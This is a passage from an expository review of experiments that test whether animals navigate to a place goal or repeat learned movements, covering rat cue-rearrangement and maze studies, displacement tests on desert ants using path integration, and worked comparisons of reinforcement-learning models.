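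- Fenton and colleagues (1994) found that rats trained in a pool with four cues could still find their way after any two were gone. For rats trained with only two cues, replacing both with new ones caused a large disruption.

No single landmark was necessary in either experiment, but a rat might have learned about each cue separately, so that any remaining cue would be enough. Diviney, Fey and Commins (2013), in *Hippocampal contribution to vector model hypothesis during cue-dependent navigation*, point out that rats can solve the pool task by associating individual cues with escape, without learning the layout of the room.

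Rearranging the cues tests this better than removing them. In an experiment by Suzuki and colleagues (1980), which Horne also describes, a black curtain surrounded a radial maze with eight arms, and distinct objects marked seven of them. The rats entered three arms, waited two and a half minutes, and then had to choose arms they had not visited. During the wait, the experimenters sometimes rotated the arms and objects together by 180 degrees, and sometimes shuffled them, keeping each object with its arm. Rotation had little effect on the rats' choices, but shuffling made them worse. Shuffling should not have mattered if the rats had remembered each visited arm only by its object, so they must have been using the arrangement of the objects.

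Rotating every cue together does not distinguish a place goal from a direction strategy, because the place and the compass direction both rotate with the cues.

An animal can also use a landmark to find a goal some distance away from it. Hamilton and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Pearce and colleagues in which the platform was always at a fixed distance and direction from one conspicuous object. Rats with hippocampal damage could learn to find it, although they could not solve the standard pool task. When the experimenter moves the object, a rat that has learned this should search at the same distance and direction from the object's new position, so that spot should be scored as well as the object itself.

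A rat that follows a moved landmark may still know the place, just as a rat that repeats a turn may. Poulter (2013) found that hippocampal damage improved rats' learning about a landmark, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, improved their learning from room cues. Poulter took this to mean that the two kinds of learning compete in healthy rats.

### A checklist for four candidates

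In the checklist, the rat was trained from the south with food in the west arm, and a lamp stood just beyond the food among several other objects.

| Candidates | Probe that separates them | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|
| Turn or direction | Start from the north | Turn: east arm. Direction: west arm |
| Turn or landmark | Start from the north | Turn: east arm. Landmark: west arm |
| Turn or place | Start from the north | Turn: east arm. Place: west arm |
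| Direction or place | Slide the maze two arm lengths west, start from the south | Direction: west arm. Place: east arm |
| Direction or landmark | Move only the lamp, to just beyond the east arm | Direction: west arm. Landmark: east arm |
| Landmark or place | Move only the lamp, to just beyond the east arm | Landmark: east arm. Place: west arm |

Three probes together distinguish all six pairs of candidate explanations. Of these explanations, only a place goal predicts that a rat will enter the west arm from the north start, the east arm after the slide, and the west arm when only the lamp moves.

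A rat choosing at random would still show this pattern one time in eight, so this test also needs a group of rats. Giving every rat all three probes shows whether the same animals fit the whole pattern, but the rats may learn something from each unrewarded probe. Giving each probe to a different group, as Whyte did, avoids this problem but requires assuming that the groups learned the same thing. In either case, some rats should have a probe with nothing moved, to check that they still go to the trained place when the food or platform is gone.

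## Displacing ants that carry a home vector

The rats in the shifted pool mostly searched at a spot fixed relative to the pool, not the room. An animal can also store a goal relative to its own journey, and desert ants are the clearest examples. *Cataglyphis fortis* forages alone on the flat, almost bare salt pans of Tunisia for insects that have died in the heat. Its nest entrance is a small hole in the ground. An ant may wander far before it finds food, but it then runs home in a nearly straight line.

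The displacement test interrupts this run. The experimenter catches the ant at the food, carries it somewhere else and records where it goes.

### Path integration

The ant finds its way back to the nest by path integration, which means keeping a running sum of its own movements. It reads its direction from the sky and judges distance mainly by its steps. The sum always gives the ant its home vector, the distance and direction to the nest.

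This example uses the same kind of grid as the sliding maze, with positions in metres east and north of the nest at (0, 0). An ant walks a route with three stages and finds food at the end of the third.

| Leg | Movement | Sum so far | Home vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (15, 5) | (15, 5) | (−15, −5) |
| 2 | (−5, 15) | (10, 20) | (−10, −20) |
| 3 | (10, 10) | (20, 30) | (−20, −30) |

The ant has walked about 46 m, but its home vector is only √(20² + 30²), or about 36 m, long. The ant only has to remember this vector, not the separate legs. On the way home it keeps adding its movements to the vector, which shrinks, and the straight run ends when the vector reaches zero. Small errors build up, so the run usually ends near the nest rather than exactly at it.

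### How to run the test

Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002), in *Calibration processes in desert ant navigation*, describe a procedure that needs little equipment. With some details from other experiments, it goes as follows:

1. Sink a smooth-sided bowl of food into the ground at a measured distance from the nest, with its rim level with the surface. The ants cannot use the bowl as a landmark, and they cannot climb out until the experimenter releases them.
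2. Mark each ant with dots of paint on its first visit, so that its number of trips is known.
3. Catch an ant that has picked up food, since it will be trying to go home. Carry it to the release point in a covered tube.
4. Release it on unfamiliar ground with a painted grid, and copy its path onto squared paper. Some recent experimenters record the path with a satellite positioning antenna instead.
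5. Note where the straight run ends. Fix the rule for this beforehand, for example a turn of at least 60 degrees that the ant does not reverse within the next three metres.

In the example, the feeder is at (20, 30). The experimenter carries the ant 50 m east and releases it at (70, 30). Its home vector is still (−20, −30), so it runs about 36 m to (50, 0) and searches there. Researchers call this point the fictive nest. An animal heading for the true nest would run about 76 m to (0, 0).

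The two courses differ by about 33 degrees. In one typical experiment with 21 ants, run directions had a standard deviation of only 6 degrees, so the courses are easy to tell apart. A single ant also provides more evidence than a single rat choosing between two arms, because an ant running in a random direction would come within 12 degrees of the predicted course only about one time in 15.

### The search at the end of the run

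Wehner and Srinivasan reported in 1981 that if the ant does not find its nest at the end of the run, it walks in loops that grow larger and point in different directions, repeatedly returning to the place where the search began. After an hour, the loops cover about 10,000 square metres but are still centred on that place. According to *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, *Cataglyphis fortis* also searches this way, returning each time to the nest position given by path integration.

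The search gives a second measurement of where the ant's goal is. An ant that had only learned to run 36 m in one direction would have no reason to keep coming back to the end of that run. Getting home is a poor way to score the test, because a displaced ant can find the nest by searching. Ants that Wehner and colleagues displaced by 2.5 to 7.5 m eventually found the true nest, but only by searching, and those displaced by 10 m sometimes searched for half an hour or more. The experimenter should therefore score the direction and end of the straight run.

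### Ants that stop early

Some ants run only part of their home vector. Narendra (2007), in *Homing strategies of the Australian desert ant Melophorus bagoti I*, studied a species that lives among grass tussocks, shrubs and scattered trees. Ants that travelled out over familiar ground and were then released on unfamiliar ground ran about half the outward distance. When the outward and homeward trips both took place in plain channels that hid the surroundings, the ants ran the full distance. They can therefore measure the whole distance, but unfamiliar surroundings make them stop early.

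Part of the difference seems to be due to species. Researchers compared *Melophorus* ants nesting on a bare field with *Cataglyphis fortis* on a salt pan. When nobody moved the ants, 18 of 20 *Cataglyphis* ran straight into the nest, but 16 of 18 *Melophorus* began searching before they reached it. *Cataglyphis* does not always run the full distance either. After walking 15 m along a channel, displaced ants ran an average of only 11 m over open ground.

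Familiarity with the route also affects how far displaced ants follow their home vector. Schwarz, Wystrach and Cheng (2017), in *Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, put a feeder 8 m from a *Melophorus* nest. They tested some ants on their first visit and others after two days of travelling back and forth. When released on unfamiliar ground, the newcomers ran about 80% of their home vector and the experienced ants about 40%. These figures are based on the farthest point each ant reached in its first 10 m of walking, which probably gives higher values than other methods. Schwarz and his colleagues suggest that ants that know their route well more readily recognise that another place is strange.

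In this experiment, *Melophorus* ants that ended their homeward run early centred their search between the release point and the fictive nest, and this centre did not drift towards the fictive nest as they searched. Schwarz and colleagues could not say why. The direction of the run is therefore a better guide than its length to where such an ant expects its nest to be.

Displaced ants with short home vectors sometimes don't run in any consistent direction. In *Compass cues used by a nocturnal bull ant, Myrmecia midas*, Freas, Narendra and Cheng found that displaced ants with vectors of 5 m or less set off in random directions, while those with vectors of 10 m or more headed for the fictive nest. An experimenter who had tested only the short distance might have concluded that these ants do not use path integration.

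### Why the run is not a movement habit

A single displacement does not rule out a habit, because an ant that has learned to run 36 m in one compass direction whenever it leaves the feeder would also end up at (50, 0). The experimenter has to change the outward trip to distinguish this habit from a home vector.

Suppose on its next trip the same ant finds food at a second feeder, at (−10, 25). Its home vector is now (10, −25). The experimenter again carries it 50 m east, to (40, 25).

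| What controls the run | End of run, first feeder | End of run, second feeder |
|---|---|---|
| The home vector | (50, 0) | (50, 0) |
| A habit of repeating the run from the first feeder | (50, 0) | (20, −5) |
| Heading for the true nest | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

An ant with a home vector makes a different run for each feeder position but always ends up 50 m east of the nest, because its run equals the nest's position minus the feeder's.

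In *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999) trained ants for several days to reach one feeder through a channel, and occasionally let some of them walk the same distance to another feeder in a different direction. On open ground, ants taken from the usual feeder ran roughly west (267 degrees), and those from the other feeder ran roughly north-west (314 degrees). Ants following a learned heading would have run in the same direction from both feeders.

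Habits also need practice, but ants run their home vector without any. Wehner and colleagues marked ants on their first visit to the feeder and displaced them immediately. The ants had never run home from that feeder, but they headed for the fictive nest. The newcomers that Schwarz and colleagues tested also headed for it over most of the distance.

Ants caught at the end of the journey make a good comparison group because they have just made the same trip as the others, but their home vector is close to zero. Schwarz and colleagues caught some ants at the feeder, some halfway home and some just before they entered the nest, leaving them with about 8, 4 and 0 m of vector respectively. On the same test ground, ants with more vector left ran farther in the home direction. Those with none left searched around the release point and drifted slightly back towards where the feeder would have been.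 If release had triggered a practised run, all three groups would have made that run.

*Ant Navigation* describes a harder version of this comparison, in which the ants were released at a place they had passed on their way out. Ants caught halfway home ran in the direction of their home vector, as they did on unknown ground. They did not retrace their outward route, although it would have led them back to the nest.

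### Stilts and stumps

Researchers in Tunisia changed the length of ants' legs to test how the ants measure the length of the vector. They trained ants to walk 10 m along a channel to food. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants as stilts and cut the legs of others short. They then put the ants in a second channel and noted where the ants stopped running straight and began to turn back and forth.

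| Legs changed at the feeder | Distance run before searching | Distance on a later trip, with the changed legs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.20 m | Not needed |
| Lengthened | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Shortened | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

These are median distances for groups of 25 ants. An ant that takes as many steps home as it took on the way out will go too far on long legs and not far enough on short ones. On a later trip, the ants walked out and back on the same changed legs, and the error disappeared. A habit of running 10 m or a fixed number of steps would not have adjusted to the new outward trip.

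The results for stilts fit the step explanation less closely than those for stumps. High-speed video showed that stilts lengthened the stride by only about 14%, which would bring an ant to about 11.6 m. The researchers predicted 14.25 m by correcting for walking speed, because faster ants take longer strides. But the ants on stilts walked slightly more slowly than normal ones, and the correction assumed a higher speed than they averaged. Their slower pace does rule out the possibility that ants run for as long as the outward trip took, because ants on stilts would then have stopped short.

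### Ants that run away from home

Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, used the running sum to send ants in the wrong direction. They made homebound ants follow a familiar landmark route from the feeder to the nest repeatedly, returning them to the feeder after each run.

Suppose the nest is 10 m south of the feeder. At the feeder, the home vector is 10 m south, and after one run it is zero. If the experimenter carries the ant back to the feeder before it can enter the nest, the vector stays at zero, because only the ant's own walking changes it. The ant then follows the landmarks south again, and its home vector becomes 10 m north. After a third run, it is 20 m north.

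When Andel and Wehner tested ants treated in this way, the ants ran away from the nest. They had made the trip from feeder to nest many times, so they should have had a strong habit of running toward it. Andel and Wehner also conclude that the ants had no map-like knowledge, such as that the nest is always south of the feeder.

Carrying an ant to the nest entrance does not reset its home vector to zero. Researchers caught ants at a feeder 8 m from the nest and put them down less than 2 cm from the entrance. The ants ran about 8 m past it and searched there. When the researchers made other ants go inside, the ants later came out and headed for the feeder, as they would at the start of any trip. Most ants kept for five minutes in a small cage in the entrance, where they could touch their nestmates, still followed the old vector afterward. To start an ant with a zero vector, an experimenter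 must therefore either let it walk home before catching it or let it spend time inside the nest.

### Training ants on a one-way circuit

Learning may still change the home vector somewhat. Researchers test this with "open-jaw" training, in which the ant arrives at one point and starts home from another, so its route back is never the reverse of its route out.

Collett and colleagues trained ants to walk north-east through one channel to a feeder, then carried them south to a second channel that led north-west to the nest. An ant relying only on its outward trip would run south-west from the feeder, and an ant repeating the return run would go north-west. After several days, ants released on open ground ran west, between the two directions. Their outward runs had also shifted, to roughly east.

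Collett and colleagues explain this with an equation. The ant moves in the direction G − X + D, where G is the sum it stored at the feeder, X is its current sum and D is a correction. It stops when the result is zero. On an ordinary trip, D is zero. On the circuit, the sum at the nest always differs from G by some amount L, so the result is zero there only if D equals L. At the feeder, the result is zero only if D is zero. If the ant adjusts D at both places, D ends up between zero and L, and the ant's course ends up between the two channels.

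Channels force the ant to walk straight home, which it would not do after a natural accident such as being blown off course. Wehner and colleagues let their ants run freely. The feeder was 5 m south of the nest, and they released the ants 7.5 m east of it, so the true nest was 56 degrees from the direction of the home vector. Over the first few displacements, the ants' course shifted towards the nest by an average of about 10 degrees and then stopped changing. If the ants had given equal weight to the outward and homeward trips, their course would have shifted by 28 or 36 degrees, depending on the method of averaging. Some ants made as many as 55 trips in a day without ever running straight home. On the eighteenth trip they still walked about 37 m to cover 9 m.

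After a single displacement, the ants' search loops leaned towards the true nest, which shortened the journey considerably. This lean also appeared on a distant test field, so the ants were not simply seeing or smelling the nest. After one ordinary trip home, both their course and their search moved back towards the original pattern.

A stimulus-response theorist could object that the freely running ants never walked the straight line home, so reward had no straight run to strengthen. The ants in the channels, however, walked the same straight return for days and still did not repeat it when they were free to choose. Training adjusts the home vector, but it did not give the ants in either experiment a homeward run that was independent of the outward one.

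### Local vectors

Ants and bees also have something closer to a movement habit. A local vector is a movement of a certain direction and length that an animal has learned to make when it meets a familiar landmark. *The Guidance of Desert Ants by Extended Landmarks* cites experiments in which researchers moved a landmark on honeybees' familiar route. The bees' local vector moved by the same amount, even when this shortened the whole flight. So the bees did not correct their course to reach the food's location, as an animal with a place goal would.

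An experimenter can find out which kind of vector controls a run by presenting the same landmark to ants with different home vectors. The runs should be the same if a local vector controls them and differ if the home vector does. On familiar routes, local vectors often override the home vector, but the ant keeps updating its home vector. That is why Andel and Wehner's ants could follow the landmarks correctly and still build up a home vector pointing in the wrong direction.

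*Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* (2026), by Bollig, Freire and colleagues, suggests that the trigger can be an encounter with rival ants instead of an object. The researchers set up a feeding area 10 m from a nest, and the nest's ants met and fought ants from another colony there. The next day, the researchers caught ants from that nest at a small feeder in the same direction and let them run off their home vector on a distant field. They then held each ant for a minute, either alone or with four ants from the rival colony. The ten ants held with rivals searched more towards the direction that led from the feeding area to the nest than the ten held alone did.

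Bollig and colleagues interpret this as a local vector tied to the place where the ants fought. However, that vector pointed the same way as the run the ants had just finished, so meeting rivals may have made them continue in that direction. The researchers had already found in a separate experiment that contact with foreign ants widens the search. Testing ants that had never fought at the feeding area, or placing the feeder in a different direction from the fights, would help to separate the explanations.

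### What missing the nest means

A displaced ant that runs to the fictive nest misses its real nest, but it is still heading for a location, which it stores relative to its own travel since leaving the nest. It would seem to have no goal, or to be carrying out a fixed movement, if the experimenter defined the goal only as a spot on the ground. An ant that centres its search on the true nest must have found it by some feature of the surroundings. Moving an animal without its knowledge therefore shows whether it locates its goal by its own travel or by its surroundings, and the same reasoning could apply to a recurrent policy that kept a running sum of its own movements.

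An ant that still has a home vector to run may miss its nest even when released right beside it. Ants can find a nest by the carbon dioxide that drifts from its entrance. In *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026) released homing ants half a metre downwind of their own nest. Over 90% of the ants with 10 m of home vector left ignored the plume and ran on, away from the nest, while 97% of those that had already run the full length of their vector followed it.

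Ignoring the plume probably protects the ants. Every nest gives off carbon dioxide, and ants attack intruders from other colonies, so an ant that followed the first plume it met could be killed. Keeping ants in the sun for up to two hours before the test did not make them more willing to enter, although the heat killed some of them. Ants that are already searching, however, often follow the plume. Spehr and colleagues let ants run off their vector and search until they were 10 m from where the search began, which gave the ants a new 10 m vector. About 70% of these ants then followed the plume into their own nest, and a third of those tested at a foreign nest entered it.

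The same ant, with the same need to get home, may therefore walk past its nest or enter it depending on its recent travel. Before concluding that an animal has no goal, the experimenter should know how much of its home vector is left and whether it has begun to search for the nest.

Some displaced animals do reach the true nest. *Ultra Low-Power, Lightweight, Probabilistic RSS-Based Path Reconstruction* (2026) describes a radio tracking system tested on bumblebees that researchers caught as they returned to the nest and then released elsewhere. Three of the tagged bees were seen again, a few minutes to several hours later. One took about ten minutes, and its reconstructed path went around a group of trees, along a row of trees at the edge of the field and back to the nest. This bee was almost home when it was caught, so its home vector could not have led it back. Bumblebees are known to follow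 lines in the landscape, which fits the path, but we cannot tell from one flight whether the bee knew where the row of trees led.

Being caught and carried may also disturb an animal's navigation. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* describes a test that reduces this problem by having the bee move itself. Researchers made bees leaving the hive fly through a tunnel that pointed away from their usual course, and recorded which way they turned when they came out. The bees immediately turned towards where the feeder should have been, although nothing in the nearby landscape could have guided that turn. Newly recruited bees made the same correction as experienced ones. The method is limited because the bees were reluctant to fly detours of more than 60 degrees.

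## Blocking the learned route: detours and short cuts

The third kind of test closes the learned route, so the animal cannot repeat the movements it has practised. Its goal, if it has one, stays where it was. In a detour task, another route to the goal is still open, and the animal usually knows it already. In a short-cut test, the experimenter also adds paths that the animal has never used, one of which leads more directly to the goal. Rats have done much better in detour tasks than in short-cut tests.

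### Tolman and Honzik's three paths

The best-known detour task has three paths of different lengths that lead from one junction to one food box. A researcher named Hsiao used such a maze in 1929, and Tolman and his colleague Honzik repeated the experiment with more rats in 1930, according to Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*. Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, describe Tolman and Honzik's procedure, which they copied for simulated rats:

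1. Let path 1 (the shortest) and path 2 (the middle one) join before the food, so that they share a final stretch. Keep path 3 (the longest) separate all the way. Put a one-way gate where paths 1 and 2 join, so that a rat coming up path 1 cannot turn back down path 2.
2. On the first day, send the rat once along each path, then let it choose freely for nine runs. It should come to prefer path 1.
3. On days 2 to 14, put a block on path 1, before the join, for ten runs a day. Keep the other two paths shut until the rat has met the block and come back to the junction, then let it choose between them. Leave path 1 open on two other runs a day, to maintain the preference for it.
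4. On day 15, move the block to the shared stretch, where it closes both path 1 and path 2. Give seven runs, and record which path the rat takes when it returns to the junction.

By day 15 the rat has met a block on path 1 about 130 times, and path 2 was the quickest way round it each time. A rat with a movement habit should therefore return to the junction and take path 2, but a rat that knows how the paths join should take path 3, because the new block closes path 2 as well.

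Tolman and Honzik's rats mostly took path 3. In 1991 Ciancia found serious problems with the experiment's method, and also found that later accounts gave the wrong maze plan or inconsistent numbers of trials. However, Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock (2010), in *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien*, point out that Dove and Thompson repeated the experiment in 1943 without its worst flaws and got the same result.

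Anyone repeating the test should give most weight to the first run with the moved block. A rat that tries path 2 once and finds it closed can learn from that failure, so its later choices are weaker evidence of what it knew beforehand.

To pass this test, a rat only needs to know that paths 1 and 2 lead into the same stretch, not where in the room the food is. Martinet and colleagues showed this with 40 simulated rats, which stored the maze mainly as a network of connected places. A signal spread through the network from the food. The block stopped the signal on both shorter paths, so the simulated rats took path 3.

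Bouchekioua and colleagues argue that the rats did not need a map of this kind, because conditioning could explain the result. If an animal learns that a light comes before a bell, and later that the bell comes before food, it will respond to the light as a sign of food, even though the light and the food never occurred together. In the same way, a rat could learn that path 2 leads to the shared stretch, then that the shared stretch is closed, and so avoid path 2. This is a reasonable alternative to a map of the whole maze, but it still assumes that the rat knows something about where path 2 leads, so neither explanation reduces the choice to a practised movement.

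### The short-cut maze of 1946

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish built this maze to test whether any rats met their definition of expecting food at a location. They trained 56 female rats to cross a round table three feet wide, enter a walled alley on the far side, and follow a path that turned left, right and right again to a food box. A five-watt lamp just behind the food was the only light in the room. Each rat made five complete runs.

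On the test day the researchers blocked the alley, removed the food box and the rest of the path, and put 18 new paths around the table, ten degrees apart. Twelve were six feet long, and the six on the far left were two feet long because the room was too small. The researchers counted a choice when the rat ran to the end of a long path within six minutes.

Three rats never chose a path. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) took path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had picked at random among the 12 long paths, only four or five would have taken it. Nine rats took path 1, at the far right. Only 9% of the rats took one of the two paths closest to the blocked alley, although a rat that tried to repeat its trained movement would probably have taken one of those.

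Tolman and colleagues report that the rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose a path, and none took less than 85 seconds. Every rat first went round the table and tried more than one path. Eight rats ran out along short paths, and the researchers counted their next choice instead. The 36% figure is therefore the share of rats that settled on path 6 after looking around, not the share that set off towards the food at once.

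One main objection to reading this result as evidence of a map is that the rats may simply have run towards the lamp. Tolman and his colleagues replied that the rats needed some landmark to work out where they were. They also pointed out that the lamp looked much the same from paths 5 and 7 as from path 6, yet only five rats took path 5 or 7. But the rats had time to compare the views from several paths, and may have picked the path whose view looked most like the end of the training run.

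The other objection is that a rat could have used path integration and remembered the vector from the table to the food. This matters for the claim that rats have maps, but less for the choice between a place goal and a movement habit, because such a rat, like a displaced ant, is still heading for a location. But path integration produces small errors, so these rats should often have ended up on the paths next to path 6, and few of Tolman's rats did.

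### What happened when others repeated it

Tolman and his colleagues thought that more training would have sent the other rats down the short cut too. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan tested this in 1947. *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue* (Williams, 1974) reports that their rats showed no significant tendency to take the short cut, even with up to nine periods of training, and that 30% took a path next to the blocked one. In 1948, Gentry, Brown and Lee required rats to reach a set standard before the test, and 52.5% took a path next to the blocked one. In the same year, only 5.6% of Kendler and Gasser's rats took the short cut.

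In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) gathered every published experiment with this kind of maze, 47 experiments from 13 studies on rats, monkeys and people, including the original. They classified each experiment by the path its subjects preferred.

| Path preferred more often than chance | Share of the 47 experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the trained path | 32% |
| None | 26% |
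| The short cut | 17% |
| One with no special feature | 13% |
| The outermost | 6% |
| Towards or away from a light or other cue | 6% |

The review counted ties in favour of the short cut, so 17% may be too high. The experiments also differ a good deal in their mazes, scoring and training, and several of the positive results are weak. One came from four blind rats. Another came from a small maze in which the short cut was next to the trained path, and a second experiment in the same study did not replicate the result.

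The lamp does not seem to explain why Tolman's rats did so well. Gentry's group in 1947, and later Birch and Korn, moved the lamp in copies of the maze, and the rats did not follow it. In a circular version, Gentry's group put the food and the lamp on the opposite side of the table from the start of the trained path. Most rats took paths next to the trained one, directly away from both. In virtual versions of the maze, however, many human participants went towards the light even when the researchers had moved it away from the goal.

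Duvelle and Grieves could not identify what made the 1946 rats different. Those rats had just spent 18 days in another maze, which may have made them calmer in a strange one. The 1946 researchers also rotated the table between rats but left the paths in place, so a rat could have followed another's scent. The position of the rats' home cages may have mattered too. Ritchie found a year later, in the same laboratory, that rats in a cross maze steered by their home cages, and the 1946 report does not give the cages' location.

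Gentry's group found that even rats that had never run the trained route preferred the path beside the blocked one, and that this preference disappeared when the researchers removed the trained route from the maze. In trained rats, the same preference looks like a movement habit or a direction strategy, because that path comes closest to the trained movement. An experimenter therefore needs an untrained group in the same apparatus to tell which choices the maze itself encourages.

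A subject that fails to take the short cut may still know where the goal is. After one of the virtual experiments, the researchers asked participants to point to the goal from the middle of the maze. The group that took the short cut most often was no better at pointing than the others. Muir and Taube recorded brain cells that signal which way a rat's head is facing. The cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree between training and test, but the rats took the short cut first in only one of 16 tests.

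### Prior experience of the space

In the three-path maze, the rats have already run on every path and only the block's position is new, whereas in the short-cut maze the paths themselves are new. Some rats respond to the change by exploring, and others by refusing to move. In one of Birch and Korn's experiments, 53% of the rats never made a final choice, but a rat that made no choice may still have known where the food was.

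Dudchenko and Grieves (2013), in *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, directly tested how experience affects rats' use of short cuts. In their first experiment, eight rats had 110 training trials in a row of four square boxes joined by alleys. The researchers then blocked the trained route and offered a short cut along with other routes, and the rats did not prefer the short cut. They still did not prefer it after more training on platforms that they could see from one another. In the third experiment, some of the 11 new rats explored the short cut beforehand without reward, and only those rats took it. Dudchenko and Grieves concluded that for rats "the use of a shortcut requires learning".

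Defenders of cognitive maps can accept this, because on Tolman's view rats build a map by exploring, so the map would not include ground a rat has never been on. The unrewarded exploration is also awkward for stimulus-response theorists, since food had never strengthened the run along the short cut. The rats must have combined what they learned while exploring with what they knew about the food.

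Experience of the short cut also weakens the test, because a rat that has walked the route may remember where it leads and so not need to infer anything about ground it has never crossed. Experimenters who want to show such an inference have to use a new path, which may frighten or distract the animal. Bennett argued in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* (1996) that no experiment had conclusively shown animals using a map to take new short cuts, because simpler explanations were always possible. A familiar alternative route is the better choice for someone who only needs to separate a place goal from a movement habit.

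### What three learning algorithms predict

Reinforcement learning offers a more precise way to say what an animal or program might know about a maze. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of learner.

- A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each place, meaning the reward it expects to follow. It does not store what the action leads to.
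- A learner with a successor representation stores predictions of which places it will visit after each place, and separately stores the reward at each place. It multiplies the two to get a value.
- A model-based planner stores which place each action leads to, and works out the best route when it needs one.

Here is a version of Tolman and Honzik's maze on a grid of 16 squares. J is the junction and F is the food.

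| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z5 | Z6 | F | wall |
| Z4 | wall | S | Y3 |
| Z3 | wall | X | Y2 |
| Z2 | Z1 | J | Y1 |

Path 1 runs from J through X and S to F and takes three steps. Path 2 runs through Y1, Y2, Y3 and S, which it shares with Path 1, and takes five. Path 3 runs through Z1 to Z6 and takes seven. A thin wall separates X from Y2, and a one-way gate lets the agent pass from Y3 to S but not back.

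The food is worth 100, and each step after the first multiplies its value by 0.9. After long training, all three learners value the paths from the junction at 100 × 0.9² = 81 for path 1, 100 × 0.9⁴ = 65.6 for path 2 and 100 × 0.9⁶ = 53.1 for path 3, so they all take path 1.

The experimenter now puts a block between S and F. The agent runs up path 1, finds the way closed, and goes back to J with no reward.

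**The model-free learner.** After each step, this learner adjusts the value of the action it has just taken:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × value of the next square − old value)

The 0.5 is the learning rate, and the value of a square is the value of the best action there. On the first failed run, the value at S drops from 100 to 50, but the values at X and J stay the same because the agent updated them before it met the block. The drop moves back one square per run. The value of path 1 at the junction is still 81 after two failed runs, then falls to 70.9 after the third and 55.7 after the fourth. Path 2 now has the highest value, 65.6, and the agent has to learn separately that it is closed too. It fails on path 2 five times, tries paths 1 and 2 once more each, and takes path 3 only on its twelfth run.

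**The successor representation.** This learner predicts that path 2 passes through S, which helps if being blocked carries a penalty. Suppose it records a penalty of 40 at S. It expects to reach S on the second step of path 1 and the fourth step of path 2, so the penalty lowers the value of path 1 by 0.9 × 40 = 36 and path 2 by 0.9³ × 40 = 29.2. The values become 45, 36.5 and 53.1, and the agent takes path 3 on its next run. The conditioning explanation of Tolman and Honzik's result works in much the same way.

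If the agent records no penalty, it has to change its predictions of which squares follow which. If it learns one step at a time at the same rate as the model-free learner, it would need the same eleven failed runs. A successor representation therefore adapts at once when the reward at a place changes, but slowly when the connections between places change. People often describe its speed as intermediate for this reason, though its speed on a given problem depends on whether the block amounts to a change in reward or in connections.

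The model-based planner deletes the step from S to F and recalculates. Paths 1 and 2 no longer lead to the food, but path 3 is still worth 53.1, so the planner takes it on the second run.

| Learner | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 81 | 65.6 | 53.1 | Path 1 |
| Successor representation, no cost at S | 81 | 65.6 | 53.1 | Path 1 |
| Successor representation, cost of 40 at S | 45 | 36.5 | 53.1 | Path 3 |
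| Model-based | 0 | 0 | 53.1 | Path 3 |

The test shows more when the block is beyond S, because the model-free learner and the planner then make different choices. If the experimenter instead closes the step from X to S, only path 1 is shut, and both learners correctly switch to path 2, the planner after one failed run and the model-free learner after two. These predictions are for learners that keep learning during the test, so they do not carry over directly to a trained maze agent whose policy no longer changes.

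### Rats, people and programs in the Tartarus maze

A study published in 2022 compared rats, people and these three kinds of learner on the same problem. The researchers built the Tartarus maze, a square platform two metres wide and 60 cm above the floor, from 100 removable tiles. The goal was always the same tile, which looked like all the others, and a black curtain along one side was the main landmark. Nine rats learned to run to the goal for chocolate milk. Eighteen people learned a virtual version for money, with fog that hid all but the neighbouring tiles.

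The researchers then removed tiles to leave gaps that the subjects had to go round. Every rat, person and program had the same sequence of 25 layouts, with ten starting positions on each and 45 seconds to reach the goal from each position. As the layout changed, old routes closed and new short cuts opened.

The researchers fed each subject's moves to the three learners and calculated the probability each learner assigned to them. The successor representation fitted best, assigning the highest probability in 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The model-free learner fitted worst. The paths of both species were also closest in shape to those of the successor representation, and human paths showed some similarity to the planner's.

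The best-fitting of the three simulated learners may still be the wrong model. Rats and people reached the goal more often than any of the learners, and their paths were more like each other's than like any learner's. When the learners ran on their own, the planner was the most successful and the successor representation came second. Because the goal never moved, a subject could have done well by keeping track of the goal's direction and going around the gaps, and none of the three learners worked that way.

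In another experiment with people, a model-based account predicted detours best. Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, had participants cross an on-screen grid of four by seven squares, with hidden obstacles and squares that lost them points. After 120 practice trials and a short test, the researchers blocked the best route on about a third of the trials. They fitted 12 models to the trials without a block and used them to predict the trials with one. They describe the successor representation as limited when the environment changes. Their participants had practised at length on one grid and knew that a route might close, which may have made planning easier than in the Tartarus maze.

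Brain recordings show how quickly animals can take in a detour once they are on it. When an animal runs, place cells in its hippocampus fire in rapid sequences that follow the order of places along its path, at about ten times the speed of the run. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, published in August 2025 by George Dragoi's laboratory at Yale, reports that these sequences appeared for the new stretch within the first lap of the detour. The researchers suggest that the brain may have had suitable sequences ready beforehand. Because the animals were already running the detour, the result does not show that they had planned to take it.

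### Passing without a map or a plan

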